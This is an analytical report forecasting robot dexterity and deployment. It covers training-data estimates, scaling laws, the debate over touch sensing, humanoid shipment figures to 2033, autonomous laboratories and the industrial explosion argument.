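Generalist had 270,000 hours in November 2025 and more than 500,000 five months later, so it was adding at least 10,000 hours a week. At a constant 10,000, it would need about 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's benchmark. It would get there in 2036 if its rate doubled every year from late 2025, and in 2033 if the rate tripled.

Robots may not need that much data, though. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence thinks the datasets used to train models on both images and text are 10 to 100 times larger than his company's, according to Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*. Starting from 10,000 hours, matching them would take 100,000 to 1 million hours. Generalist is already within that range, but its latest model still succeeds at only 59% of short tasks after one demonstration. Either Levine's range is too low, or an hour of data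 from a wearable recorder is less useful than an hour from a robot, or robots lack something besides data. Goldberg, by contrast, said that robots will need much more data than language models because training them is more complex, in an interview with UC Berkeley News that The Robot Report also published as *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

It Can Think, a robotics newsletter, makes the most optimistic calculation. Its target is 2 trillion tokens, the size of the language model Llama 2's training set. Successive camera frames are nearly identical, so it counts only ten useful tokens per second, which gives about 6,300 years of recording. Allowing for downtime and wasted data raises this to 70,000 years, which a fleet of 1,000 robots would cut to 70. The newsletter then adds ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for each year of robot data,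 divides by ten twice, and gets 0.7 years.

Dividing by ten twice overstates the gain. One year of robot data plus ten of simulation plus ten of video makes 21 years of data, not 100, so the result should be about 3.3 years. That is still very short, but the estimate holds only if an hour of simulation or video is as useful as an hour of robot data.

### Where more data could come from

Teleoperation records exactly what the robot saw and did, but an hour of work produces at most an hour of data. To reach 880 million hours in five years, companies would need about 88,000 full-time operators. At an assumed $20 an hour, their wages would total about $18 billion, less than a tenth of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. The robots would cost extra, and the operators would need a huge variety of tasks and places, since recording the same towel a million times wouldn't help much. The largest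 technology companies could still afford to close the gap this way if they were confident that it would work.

Video of people is far cheaper. In May 2026 a startup called Shift offered to clean New Yorkers' apartments for free, with cleaners who wore cameras on their caps. But video doesn't give the exact position of each finger in three dimensions, and it contains no direct record of force. Goldberg doesn't expect researchers to be able to recover precise hand movements from ordinary video in the foreseeable future.

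Wearable recorders avoid part of this problem. Generalist's workers wear pincers on their hands that record small movements as well as images, so they can collect data in ordinary homes and workplaces without a robot. Generalist pretrained GEN-0 and GEN-1 on these recordings and then trained them on a small amount of robot data. For GEN-1 this was about an hour per task. The company reports these success rates:

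| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist's results are the best evidence that recordings of people can help robots. Pretraining raised GEN-0's average from 19% to 64%. The further rise to 99% is harder to interpret because GEN-1 combined more data, better algorithms and practice with rewards. Generalist also chose the tasks and says that others it tried did not reach 99%.

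Simulation is the only one of these sources that turns compute directly into data. It works very well for walking. The robot company Figure says it gets years of simulated practice in a few hours. Skild AI trained a model that could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed its legs in half.

Objects are harder to simulate because tiny errors in friction or shape can decide whether a grip holds. Handling them is also harder to learn by trial and error. In 2017 researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. When they rewarded only complete success, training failed because the robot almost never succeeded by chance. With extra rewards for intermediate steps, it learned in 50 hours but hammered awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and with better technique.

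Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI recently tried to overcome the errors by generating 5,704 hours of varied practice in 94,200 simulated environments. A real robot could then do several simple tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers did not attempt tasks with tight-fitting parts, cloth, food or liquids, which current simulators reproduce poorly, so their results don't cover most cooking, laundry and repair work.

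A learned world model might eventually handle those materials. This neural network learns from video, instead of engineers' equations, to predict what the robot's cameras will see after a given movement. Smart Industry's *Robotics isn’t having its ChatGPT moment just yet*, an opinion article, claims that companies using video-trained models get results from 10 hours of demonstrations where others need 100,000. A forecaster shouldn't rely on a claim that large until someone publishes test results. The article also calls turning predicted video into real-time movement "an unsolved engineering problem".

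Robots at work could provide the most realistic data. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of recordings in about four years. That is around 520 packages per robot-hour. Its robots drop a package "a few times an hour". If that means three times, they drop about 0.6% of packages. Ambi has also used the data to teach its robots to stack packages, which is a different skill from sorting.

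A fleet of 100,000 robots working eight hours a day would record 33,000 years of data annually and match Goldberg's benchmark in three years. But nobody will buy 100,000 robots until they are useful, which Skild AI's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, calls a "chicken-and-egg problem". Goldberg proposes combining learning with conventional engineering, such as motion planning based on geometry and physics, so that robots become good enough to sell in a few narrow jobs first. This route is reliable, but probably slow because data from such jobs covers few kinds of object.

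### What scaling laws have measured

A scaling law is a formula for how performance improves with more data, larger models or more compute. If robots follow one, developers can estimate what an extra million hours would achieve before paying for them. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, fits the formula

L(D) = (D꜀ ÷ D)^α,

where D is the number of movement sequences in the pretraining data, L is the model's error when it predicts the next movement in recordings it has not seen, and D꜀ and α are constants for each set of tasks. If α were 0.1 (an invented value), ten times as much data would cut the error by 21%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. A law can therefore hold perfectly and still promise slow progress.

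More pretraining data reduced the error on all 16 sets of tasks that Generalist tried. Models with 1 billion parameters (the internal values learned in training) soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with 6 or 7 billion kept improving.

Prediction error is an imperfect guide to what a robot can do. The test compares the model's movements with a person's at each moment of a recording, so the model's mistakes don't affect what happens next, as they would on a real robot. Generalist therefore also tested real robots, with evaluators who didn't know which model they were watching. Models with more pretraining data succeeded more often after the same 5.6 hours of task-specific training. The highest success rates, up to 99% on some tasks, came from models that also had over 550 hours of task-specific data.

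Genesis, another robot company, found a similar pattern. Prediction error fell with larger models and more compute, and its robots did better on unfamiliar tasks with more pretraining data. But the second result comes from a simulator. Each point on the chart represents 200 test set-ups and more than 150 hours of robot time, and the company estimates the whole chart would have taken 2,700 hours with real robots. In May it promised to show later how closely its simulated scores match real ones.

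Ai, Dai and colleagues, most of them at universities, trained one model to control about 1,000 simulated robot bodies, including humanoids and robots with four or six legs. The model could then control real robots it had never trained on. This supports the broad idea that variety helps robots generalise, but the study varied the number of bodies, and its robots walked instead of handling objects.

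None of these studies measured how often a real robot succeeds, without extra training, in a home it has never seen. Until someone publishes how that success rate changes with more data, a forecaster can reasonably expect more data to help but can't use the formula to predict when robots will reach a given success rate.

### Brooks's case for touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that more data of the usual kind will be enough. In September 2025 Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, argued roughly as follows:

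1. Machine learning mastered speech, images and language with the help of front ends that engineers had designed to extract the right information. Speech systems, for example, cut sound into short frames and separate its frequencies.
2. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, because people have never developed a way to record it, send it and replay it.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch.
4. Companies such as Figure and Tesla train their humanoids mainly on video, which leaves touch out.

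Brooks concludes that these humanoids won't become dexterous, however much video they learn from. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has to explain to investors why it doesn't make humanoids. But he has built robots for decades, and we can check his argument one premise at a time.

Brooks generalises from three cases in his claim about front ends, and one of them is now weaker evidence. He points to convolutional networks, whose built-in structure resembles part of an animal's visual system. Many newer image models have dropped most of that structure and learn it from data instead. Engineers may therefore need to design less for touch than Brooks expects, though their models would still need touch data to learn from.

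Some groups can now record touch, which weakens the claim that nobody can. Genesis collects data with a glove that has touch sensors across the hand. Brooks himself describes an MIT device that attaches a robot hand to a person's glove. The robot hand's sensors record contact while the person feels some of the force.

Individual sensors are also very good. Communications of the ACM's *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI* reports that fingertip sensors with tiny cameras inside can detect shapes 0.03–0.1 millimetres across, while people can distinguish two points only when they are about 3 millimetres apart. This comparison overstates the robots' advantage, because Brooks cites research showing that human touch receptors respond to details as small as a single fingerprint ridge. The best sensors estimate small forces to within about 0.03 newtons, while a person pressing with 1 newton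 notices a change of about 0.16 newtons. But nobody has yet built a durable skin that covers a whole hand.

Brooks's evidence that people rely on touch is strong. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. In a video from the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson's laboratory, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. She fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long when her fingertips are numbed.

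But she does light the match, and a robot that took 28 seconds to do a seven-second job would be useful in many places, particularly if it worked at night. The test understates the importance of touch, though, because she could still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had a lifetime of experience with working fingertips.

The claim that video is not enough has the most evidence against it. Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key and spread peanut butter with wrist cameras and no force sensors. This shows that vision can replace some touch, though not inside a pocket or behind a wall panel, where a camera can't see the contact. It doesn't directly refute Brooks, who was writing about humanoids that have human-like hands and learn from videos of people. Physical Intelligence's robots had simple grippers and learned from teleoperation.

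Genesis has released videos of more ambitious tasks, in which a robot with human-like hands cracks an egg with one hand, cooks for four minutes and solves a Rubik's Cube (with outside software choosing the moves). That looks like the dexterity Brooks had in mind. But Genesis changed the hands, touch data, control system and model together, so the videos don't show how much touch contributed. A better test would be to train otherwise identical robots on the same tasks with and without touch sensors.

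Brooks is probably right that robots will need a sense of touch where contact is hidden or delicate, but if he means that they can do little useful dexterous work without it, that is probably too strong. His argument is also about "today's" humanoids, and companies can add sensors to the next ones.

### Durable hands and longer memories

A dexterous hand also has to be strong and durable. Brooks says nobody has built jointed fingers with enough strength and a long enough life for real industrial use, which is why most robots still have two parallel jaws or suction cups. Communications of the ACM puts a strong human pinch at 70–100 newtons and research hands at a few dozen newtons per fingertip. The lower force is enough for many assembly jobs, but stronger hands are usually bulkier.

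A robot that picks up one object every ten seconds for 20 hours a day closes its hand 7,200 times a day, or about 2.6 million times a year. Some faults appear only after long use. According to Understanding AI, Agility Robotics found that several of its humanoids had started to fall when they crouched, because a circuit board in the leg had slowly bent until a cable came loose. A hand has more joints and wires than a leg, in a much smaller space.

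Robots also have limited memory. GEN-1.5 has a 30-second memory, and any demonstration it has to imitate takes up part of that. Physical Intelligence's text memory covers 15 minutes but loses details such as exactly how a part was leaning. Storing everything isn't practical, because a robot's sensors can produce up to a terabyte a day, or about 10 gigabytes in 15 minutes.

Théophile Gervet, the president of Genesis, isn't worried about this. He thinks robot companies should teach skills that last five to ten minutes and leave longer plans to general AI systems. Understanding AI objects that people often change their plans because of what they discover during a small step, such as a screw that has rusted in place. A planner that never learns about the screw can't adapt. This problem looks solvable, since the robot could report such discoveries to the planner, but developers will have to work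 out which ones matter.

### What faster AI research could change

More compute would not speed up data collection much. In November 2025 Generalist's computers could process 6.85 years of recordings per day of training, enough to go through all 57 years of its data in just over eight days and a week's new recordings in four hours. Larger models and simulated practice will need more compute, but for now a shortage of AI chips would slow robotics less than it would slow language models.

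AI systems that do research could help more. They could write the detailed rewards that make simulated practice laborious, improve simulators, find training methods that need fewer demonstrations, and design better sensors. The table separates this work from what companies still have to learn with real robots.

| Obstacle | What compute or AI-run research could do | What needs physical trials |
|---|---|---|
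| Too little data | Improve simulators and learn more from each example | Recording contact with cloth, food and liquids |
| Short memory | Solve most of it | Checking long tasks |
| Poor sense of touch | Design sensors and use their data better | Building sensors and wearing them out |
| Fragile hands | Suggest better designs | Months of wear |
| Unreliability in new places | Choose the most informative tests | Many attempts in many places |

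Money can speed up some physical trials more than others. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 successes in a row. At three minutes per trial, that takes one robot 150 hours, but 100 robots can do it in an hour and a half. A company with enough robots can therefore test new software quickly, which helps explain how Generalist went from 64% to 99% on its three tasks within five months.

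Testing for wear is harder to speed up, because running 100 hands for a day doesn't show what happens to one hand after 100 days. A test rig that closed a hand once a second could reach 2.6 million closures in a month, but it wouldn't expose the hand to the grease, dust and knocks of a real kitchen. If each new hand takes six months to build and another six to test in real use, a company can get through only about seven generations of hands between late 2026 and the end of 2033, however good its AI researchers are.

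## Estimating how many useful robots there could be by 2033

Manufacturers shipped roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and will probably ship more than 50,000 in 2026. Only a small share of these robots do paid work without constant help, so forecasting the number of useful robots requires estimating that share as well as production.

### Who buys humanoids

Counts of humanoid robots for 2025 range from about 7,000 to around 18,000, mainly because research firms define humanoids differently. The lowest count comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body that leaves out consumer and military robots (The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026)). Omdia counts over 13,000, according to Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research counts 16,000 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*), and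 IDC counts around 18,000, according to the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026). Companies also disagree about whether a robot on wheels qualifies. Unitree, which mostly makes robots with legs, objects to counting the wheeled ones made by its rival AgiBot.

Counterpoint Research (2026) counts more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. The third quarter added over 16,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total would be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure.

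El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown of the first half of 2026 by use:

| Use | Share of humanoids shipped |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performances | 33.6% |
| Research and recording training data | 27% |
| Guiding visitors in public places | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Warehouses and logistics | 4.9% |

Factories and warehouses therefore took about 3,900 robots, and Counterpoint says most of this use is still at the trial stage. It had forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car making would take 72% of humanoids in 2027, which now looks unlikely. Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, already puts the share for "industrial and commercial" uses above 70%, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), but that category probably includes robots that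 companies rent out for shows.

Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) estimates that only about 10% of the 20,000 humanoids built in 2025, or some 2,000, went into real-world applications. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, also puts the number actually working in the low thousands, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

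IDC's figures imply an average price of about $24,000 in 2025. Robots that do useful jobs tend to cost more than those used for dancing. Unitree's cheapest humanoids cost around $13,500, according to Sacra, while the website Medservice puts the price of the Galbot G1, which works in pharmacies, at $100,000.

Conventional robots are far more common than humanoids. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and now have 5 million in operation, according to IFR (2026). Most are arms that repeat programmed movements. If even a tenth of the arms installed each year ran learned models instead, they would outnumber all the humanoids shipped in 2026. Counting only humanoids could therefore miss many of the useful robots.

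### What the working robots do

Galbot's pharmacy robots are among the better commercial examples. They work day and night in small warehouses, fetching medicines for couriers. Medservice reports nearly 50 of these warehouses in 24 Chinese cities and says each can handle up to 1,000 orders a day. That is plausible, because at the 40 seconds per box that a reporter saw in May, 1,000 single-box orders would take about 11 hours. Galbot's project with the delivery company Meituan has moved from a pilot to daily operation.

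A pharmacy robot in Beijing grasps items successfully about 99.5% of the time, according to CGTN (2026). At 1,000 items a day, it would fail about five times, and a person has to deal with any failures the robot can't correct. Adding a new product is quick, but the robot does one kind of job in a room that Galbot has arranged for it.

Agility Robotics, an American company, has a longer record but a very small business. Its humanoid, Digit, moves plastic storage bins called totes. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) describes Digit's work at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, but gives no figures for uptime or human intervention. By September 2026, Agility claimed a total of 65,000 hours of operation. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so this is about 33 years of full-time work for one person.

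Agility earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026, and its filing shows three robots at its flagship customer, according to Nexithon Technologies. Agility also has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, due to ship from 2027. The buyer is a related party, so the order is weaker evidence of demand than one from an independent customer.

Robots can be fast at narrow jobs. The Chinese company Robot Era says its sorting robot handles up to 1,200 parcels an hour (CGTN, 2026), more than twice the average rate of Ambi Robotics' machines. AgiBot ran eight robots around the clock for six days on a tablet production line in June, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The robots loaded and moved parts with an accuracy of within a millimetre. The run totalled 1,152 robot-hours, which is enough to reveal overheating but not wear that develops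 over months.

Homes are much harder because every home is different. The robot company 1X plans to put legged humanoids into homes by the end of 2026, but it has excluded families with young children from its testing programme. Understanding AI expects the first home deployments to be quite limited, with some relying heavily on teleoperation. These deployments will be useful for collecting data, but a robot steered by a remote worker shouldn't count as autonomous.

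### Heat, falls and safety

The motors in a robot's legs work even when it stands still, because it has to keep its balance. In a 2025 university project called TWIST, a humanoid's motors overheated after 5–10 minutes of continuous use, and the robot shut down and collapsed if the researchers kept going. Unitree's G1 used to carry a light box for about five minutes and then rest for 30–60 minutes. Longer runs and 10-minute rests have since raised the share of time it can work from roughly 8–14% to 33–60%, which still wouldn't suit most factory shifts.

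A legged robot can also fall on somebody if its battery dies or a part fails. For this reason, Agility has kept its working humanoids inside enclosures. In September it announced Digit 5, which detects people and then avoids them, stops or sits down, according to *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*. The company says Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes on a 9-minute charge and can work more than 20 hours a day. Standards bodies are still writing the first international safety standard for humanoids, so many buyers may wait before letting them work beside employees.

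Wheels avoid most of these problems. A wheeled robot doesn't fall over when it loses power, and it costs less to build, but it can't climb stairs. Most warehouses and factories have flat floors, so legs will probably matter more in homes and on building sites.

### Whether parts will run short

Each powered joint needs an actuator, which usually combines a motor with a set of gears called a reducer. Reducers look like the tightest limit. If humanoid production doubled every year from 2025, in 2030 it would pass Denain and Rivière's ceiling of about 500,000 robots a year. By 2033 it would need eight times today's output of reducers, even if other robots used none. Reducer output would have to grow about 30% a year from 2025, which is fast but possible if manufacturers believe the orders will last.

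Batteries are a smaller problem. If we assume each humanoid carries a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, 4 million of them would need about as much battery capacity as 140,000 electric cars. Rare-earth magnets, which make motors small and strong, carry more political risk. China makes most of them and restricted exports in 2025, so a dispute could hurt American robot makers while leaving Chinese ones largely unaffected.

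Assembly can expand quickly. Sacra reports that Figure's factory went from making one robot a day to one an hour by April 2026. A shortage of parts is therefore more likely to delay a boom by a year or two than to prevent one.

### From robots to full-time workers

If yearly output of humanoids doubles every year from 16,000 in 2025, it will grow 256-fold to 4.1 million in 2033. The same path gives 512,000 in 2030, almost exactly what IDC (2026) and Smart Analytics Global forecast for that year. But shipments in 2026 are already well ahead of this path, so they need to grow by only about 75% a year from now on to meet those forecasts. Bank of America expects 1.2 million in 2030.

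The amount of work these robots could do is

full-time-worker equivalents = robots in service × share doing paid work × net work per robot.

All the values below are judgments about 2033:

- Robots last five years, so those in service at the end of 2033 are the ones made since the start of 2029.
- Half of them do paid work, up from about a tenth in 2025.
- A working robot runs 5,000 hours a year, 2.5 times as long as a person, at half a person's speed. It therefore does the work of 1.25 people.
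- One person at a time watches ten robots. Covering 5,000 hours takes 2.5 people, or 0.25 per robot, which leaves net work of 1 person per robot.

The next table applies these assumptions to several growth rates. Except in the first row, production starts from 54,000 in 2026.

| Growth in production | Made in 2033 | In service at end of 2033 | Full-time-worker equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling from 16,000 in 2025 | 4.1 million | 7.9 million | 4 million |
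| 1.1 times a year | 0.1 million | 0.4 million | 0.2 million |
| 1.5 times a year | 0.9 million | 2.4 million | 1.2 million |
| 1.75 times a year | 2.7 million | 6 million | 3 million |
| 2 times a year | 6.9 million | 13.4 million | 6.7 million |

Annual installations of industrial robots have grown at close to the slowest rate. They more than doubled in the ten years to 2024, according to the Daily Guardian's *Global industrial robot use doubles in a decade*, and rose 11% in 2025. Successful consumer products have grown faster. American car production rose from about 64,000 in 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T, to about 1.5 million in 1916. Apple sold about 12 million iPhones in its 2008 financial year and 231 million in 2015. Both grew by an average of about 50% a year.

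That rate is a reasonable central case, though it may be too high because cars and iPhones were already useful when their sales took off. Interact Analysis expects a commercial turning point only after 2032, and more than 700,000 humanoids a year for real-world use by 2035. Growth at a constant percentage rate from 2,000 in 2025 to that level would mean about 220,000 in 2033, roughly half the central-case figure.

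Robot lifetime has a fairly small effect on the estimate because most robots in a fast-growing fleet are new. If they lasted three years instead of five, the central fleet would shrink by only 19%. The share of robots doing paid work, their speed and the supervision they need matter far more. If only 20% of the 2.4 million robots did paid work, at a fifth of human speed and with the same supervision, they would do the work of about 120,000 people. If 80% worked at full human speed and one person could supervise 50 of them, the same fleet would do the work of 4.7 million people.

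A teleoperated robot that works at half human speed and needs its own operator gets less done than the operator could in person. It can still make sense where the work is dangerous or the operator lives somewhere with lower wages. Interact Analysis expects teleoperated humanoids to find their first real customers in these situations.

Cost could also keep the working share down. Understanding AI notes that a robot's price has historically been well under half the total cost of deploying it. On that basis, a $100,000 robot that lasts five years would cost more than $40,000 a year to do about one person's work. That could compete with wages in rich countries, but not in much of China, where most humanoids are now.

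Even in the table's fastest scenario, the number of robots would equal only about 0.2% of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. A few million robots could still transform particular jobs, such as night work in warehouses.

### Whether ten years is still the right delay

Brooks wrote in 2024 (quoted in Understanding AI) that he had rarely seen a technology reach a deployed robot less than ten years after its first laboratory demonstration. Engineers need that time to find out how a method fails when the robot works by itself. Google DeepMind presented RT-2, an early vision-language-action model, in 2023, so by this rule robots built on this approach would enter real use from about 2033. Most of the growth in the table would then come too late or consist of robots that don't do much.

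The rule rests on one person's long experience, and "rarely" allows for exceptions. There are also good reasons to expect a shorter delay now. A company can send better software to robots it has already sold and test it on many of them at once. Set-up is getting easier too. In March 2026 Generalist took a phone-packing robot to a trade show after only a few days' preparation and with no training in the hall. This impressed roboticists because a change of lighting could once make such demonstrations fail.

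But none of this speeds up durability tests on circuit boards or the writing of safety standards. Self-driving cars also took much longer to spread than their early demonstrations suggested. The delay will probably be well under ten years for jobs like Galbot's, where the objects are rigid, the room is fixed and a dropped box does little harm. Ten years still looks about right for a robot that works alone in an unfamiliar kitchen.

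## Deciding whether weak manipulation limits AI itself

Clumsy robots clearly limit how much physical work AI can do. They might also limit what AI can discover or invent. The argument for this goes as follows:

1. Some capabilities depend on knowledge that comes only from physical experiments.
2. Experiments need hands.
3. Robot hands are inadequate.
4. So those capabilities have to wait for better robots.

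The conclusion doesn't follow yet, because people can do the manual work instead of robots. The argument also has to assume that people can't run the experiments for AI fast enough.

### Which capabilities need experiments

In maths and physics, researchers can often check an idea without a lab experiment, while progress in biology "runs through the lab", as OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) puts it. AI research is more like maths in this respect, because researchers test a new training method by running it on chips, without robotic manipulation. Weak manipulation therefore doesn't slow the feedback loop in software research, except perhaps by limiting the supply of chips.

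The first premise is true of much of biology, chemistry and materials science, but AI can make a lot of progress using the results of past experiments. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude entra in laboratorio*, Anthropic's models designed new proteins to bind to 15 biological targets and succeeded with 14. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. Good designs reduce the number of experiments, but somebody still has to run the final test. Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said in an interview carried by Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* that this test will be "in real lab work" for a while.

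Software can also produce ideas faster than anyone can test them. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an AI system generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast and 16 amino acids. The researchers selected hypotheses about only five of the amino acids for testing, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*. In fields like this, speeding up experiments would help more than speeding up thinking.

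### Laboratories that don't need hands

The second premise is weaker than it sounds. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. The review *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists uses from chemical synthesis to protein engineering. Most of these laboratories avoid the dexterity problem by handling only standard containers.

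Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe an autonomous laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Each of its carts holds one instrument, such as an incubator, and a robotic arm that moves plastic plates with 384 tiny wells. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and the laboratory tested 29,527 of them in six months, though OpenAI reported more than 36,000 in a post. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with a previous record of $698.

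People did more of this work than the word "autonomous" suggests. Staff prepared and loaded the chemicals and replaced solutions that were forming solids. They also improved the DNA template and the cell extract partway through, so the better results that followed were not all due to GPT-5. The $422 figure comes from tests that staff did by hand in small tubes. The result covers only one protein, but Michael Jewett of Stanford University, whose laboratory held the previous record, called it "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

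Longer chains of operations are also possible. AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, connects more than 20 kinds of instrument (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, first presented as a preprint). It stored data in DNA and read the data back without errors, which took 11,382 machine operations, according to 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*. If any single failure had ruined the experiment, each operation would have needed a 99.994% success rate to give a 50% chance of finishing. Fixed instruments can come close to that rate, but no robot hand does. The system may also have recovered from some failures, which would lower the rate it needed. People still refilled the supplies and maintained the machines.

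Each of these laboratories can do only what its designers planned for. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a laboratory can be "highly integrated but mechanically narrow". Dissecting an animal or repairing an unfamiliar instrument still requires a person. The third premise is therefore true of general-purpose hands, but many experiments do not need them.

### AI directing human hands

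If people can do the remaining work under AI's direction, better robots are less urgent. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. All of them had internet access, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Working without a human instructor, participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

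| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close. The AI group got further on average, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

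The details suggest that manual skill was not the main problem. More than half of the internet-only group kept cells alive and growing, a skill traditionally learned from a mentor. Many more failed at joining pieces of DNA, where the AI models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong chemicals. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, so even accurate written advice may be a poor way to teach physical technique.

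The trial also used beginners, whereas an AI company can hire technicians who already know how to do most of this work. The company's limits are the cost of technicians and the number of experiments they can run in a day.

### Skilled workers and the growth of compute

Weak manipulation could still limit AI by leaving people to build and maintain the chip factories, power plants and data centers it depends on. Soben thinks a lack of skilled people may be the biggest constraint on data centers.

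Wages are a fairly small part of the problem. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) put human labour at "very roughly half" the cost of producing physical capital, such as machines and factories. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data center costs about $14 billion, excluding computing hardware. If half of that is labour, doubling everyone's pay would add $7 billion, or 16%, to the $44 billion total including hardware, which a company desperate for compute would pay.

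Labour's share of the building time is harder to estimate, because a shortage of either electricians or the equipment they install can delay a site. The number of workers needed can be projected more easily from the central chip forecast, which adds five times as much AI capacity in 2033 as in 2026. If each worker builds as much as now, that takes five times as many workers, or growth of 26% a year. Training an electrician usually takes four or five years in the United States, so until about 2031 higher pay mainly moves existing electricians from other projects. After that, it can also increase the number of electricians.

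Robots are unlikely to fill the gap by then. Rivière and Denain found that robots were still severely limited at connecting cables inside a PC, which is easier than wiring a building. AI could help sooner by planning the work and directing less experienced people.

### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar expect this to be the first stage of a much larger change, which they call an industrial explosion. They argue that once AI can do cognitive work, it will first direct human workers and later control robots that build more robots. Their third stage, in which microscopic machines build things, is much more speculative.

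In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors:

output gain = 2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12,

which they round to about 10. The first two factors bring average workers and firms up to the level of the best today. The third assumes that many office workers move to manual jobs.

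A tenfold gain seems too high for the years before 2033. Some firms are more productive because they have better workers or newer equipment, so multiplying the first two factors probably counts some of the gain twice. An accountant also can't legally wire a data center by following an AI's instructions, and many workers would object to constant monitoring. But even with a twofold gain, construction firms would need two and a half times as many workers by 2033 instead of five times as many.

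The second stage has no fixed workforce to limit it. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly machines could reproduce themselves by comparing what factories are worth with what they make:

doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value it produces in a year.

For American manufacturing, this gives a doubling time of about two years. AI control might make factories two to four times as productive, which would shorten the doubling time to a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar also calculate that a $100,000 humanoid doing $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but after adding the cost and time of building new factories, they again arrive at about a year. Elsewhere in the note they say "a few years", which better reflects the uncertainty. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

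Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar infer from other industries that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubles after every three, and the first doubling in the number of robots takes a year, a thousandfold increase takes 5.4 years, compared with ten at a constant growth rate. They think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, partly because fruit flies can multiply that fast. But the fruit fly example shows only that such speeds are physically possible for small, simple things.

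Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar starting rate from better data. He uses US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots replaced workers and most output went into building more capacity. Output would double about every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

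Some tasks may resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everyone could move to that task. By the same arithmetic, output could only double if near-future robots could do only half of all physical tasks.

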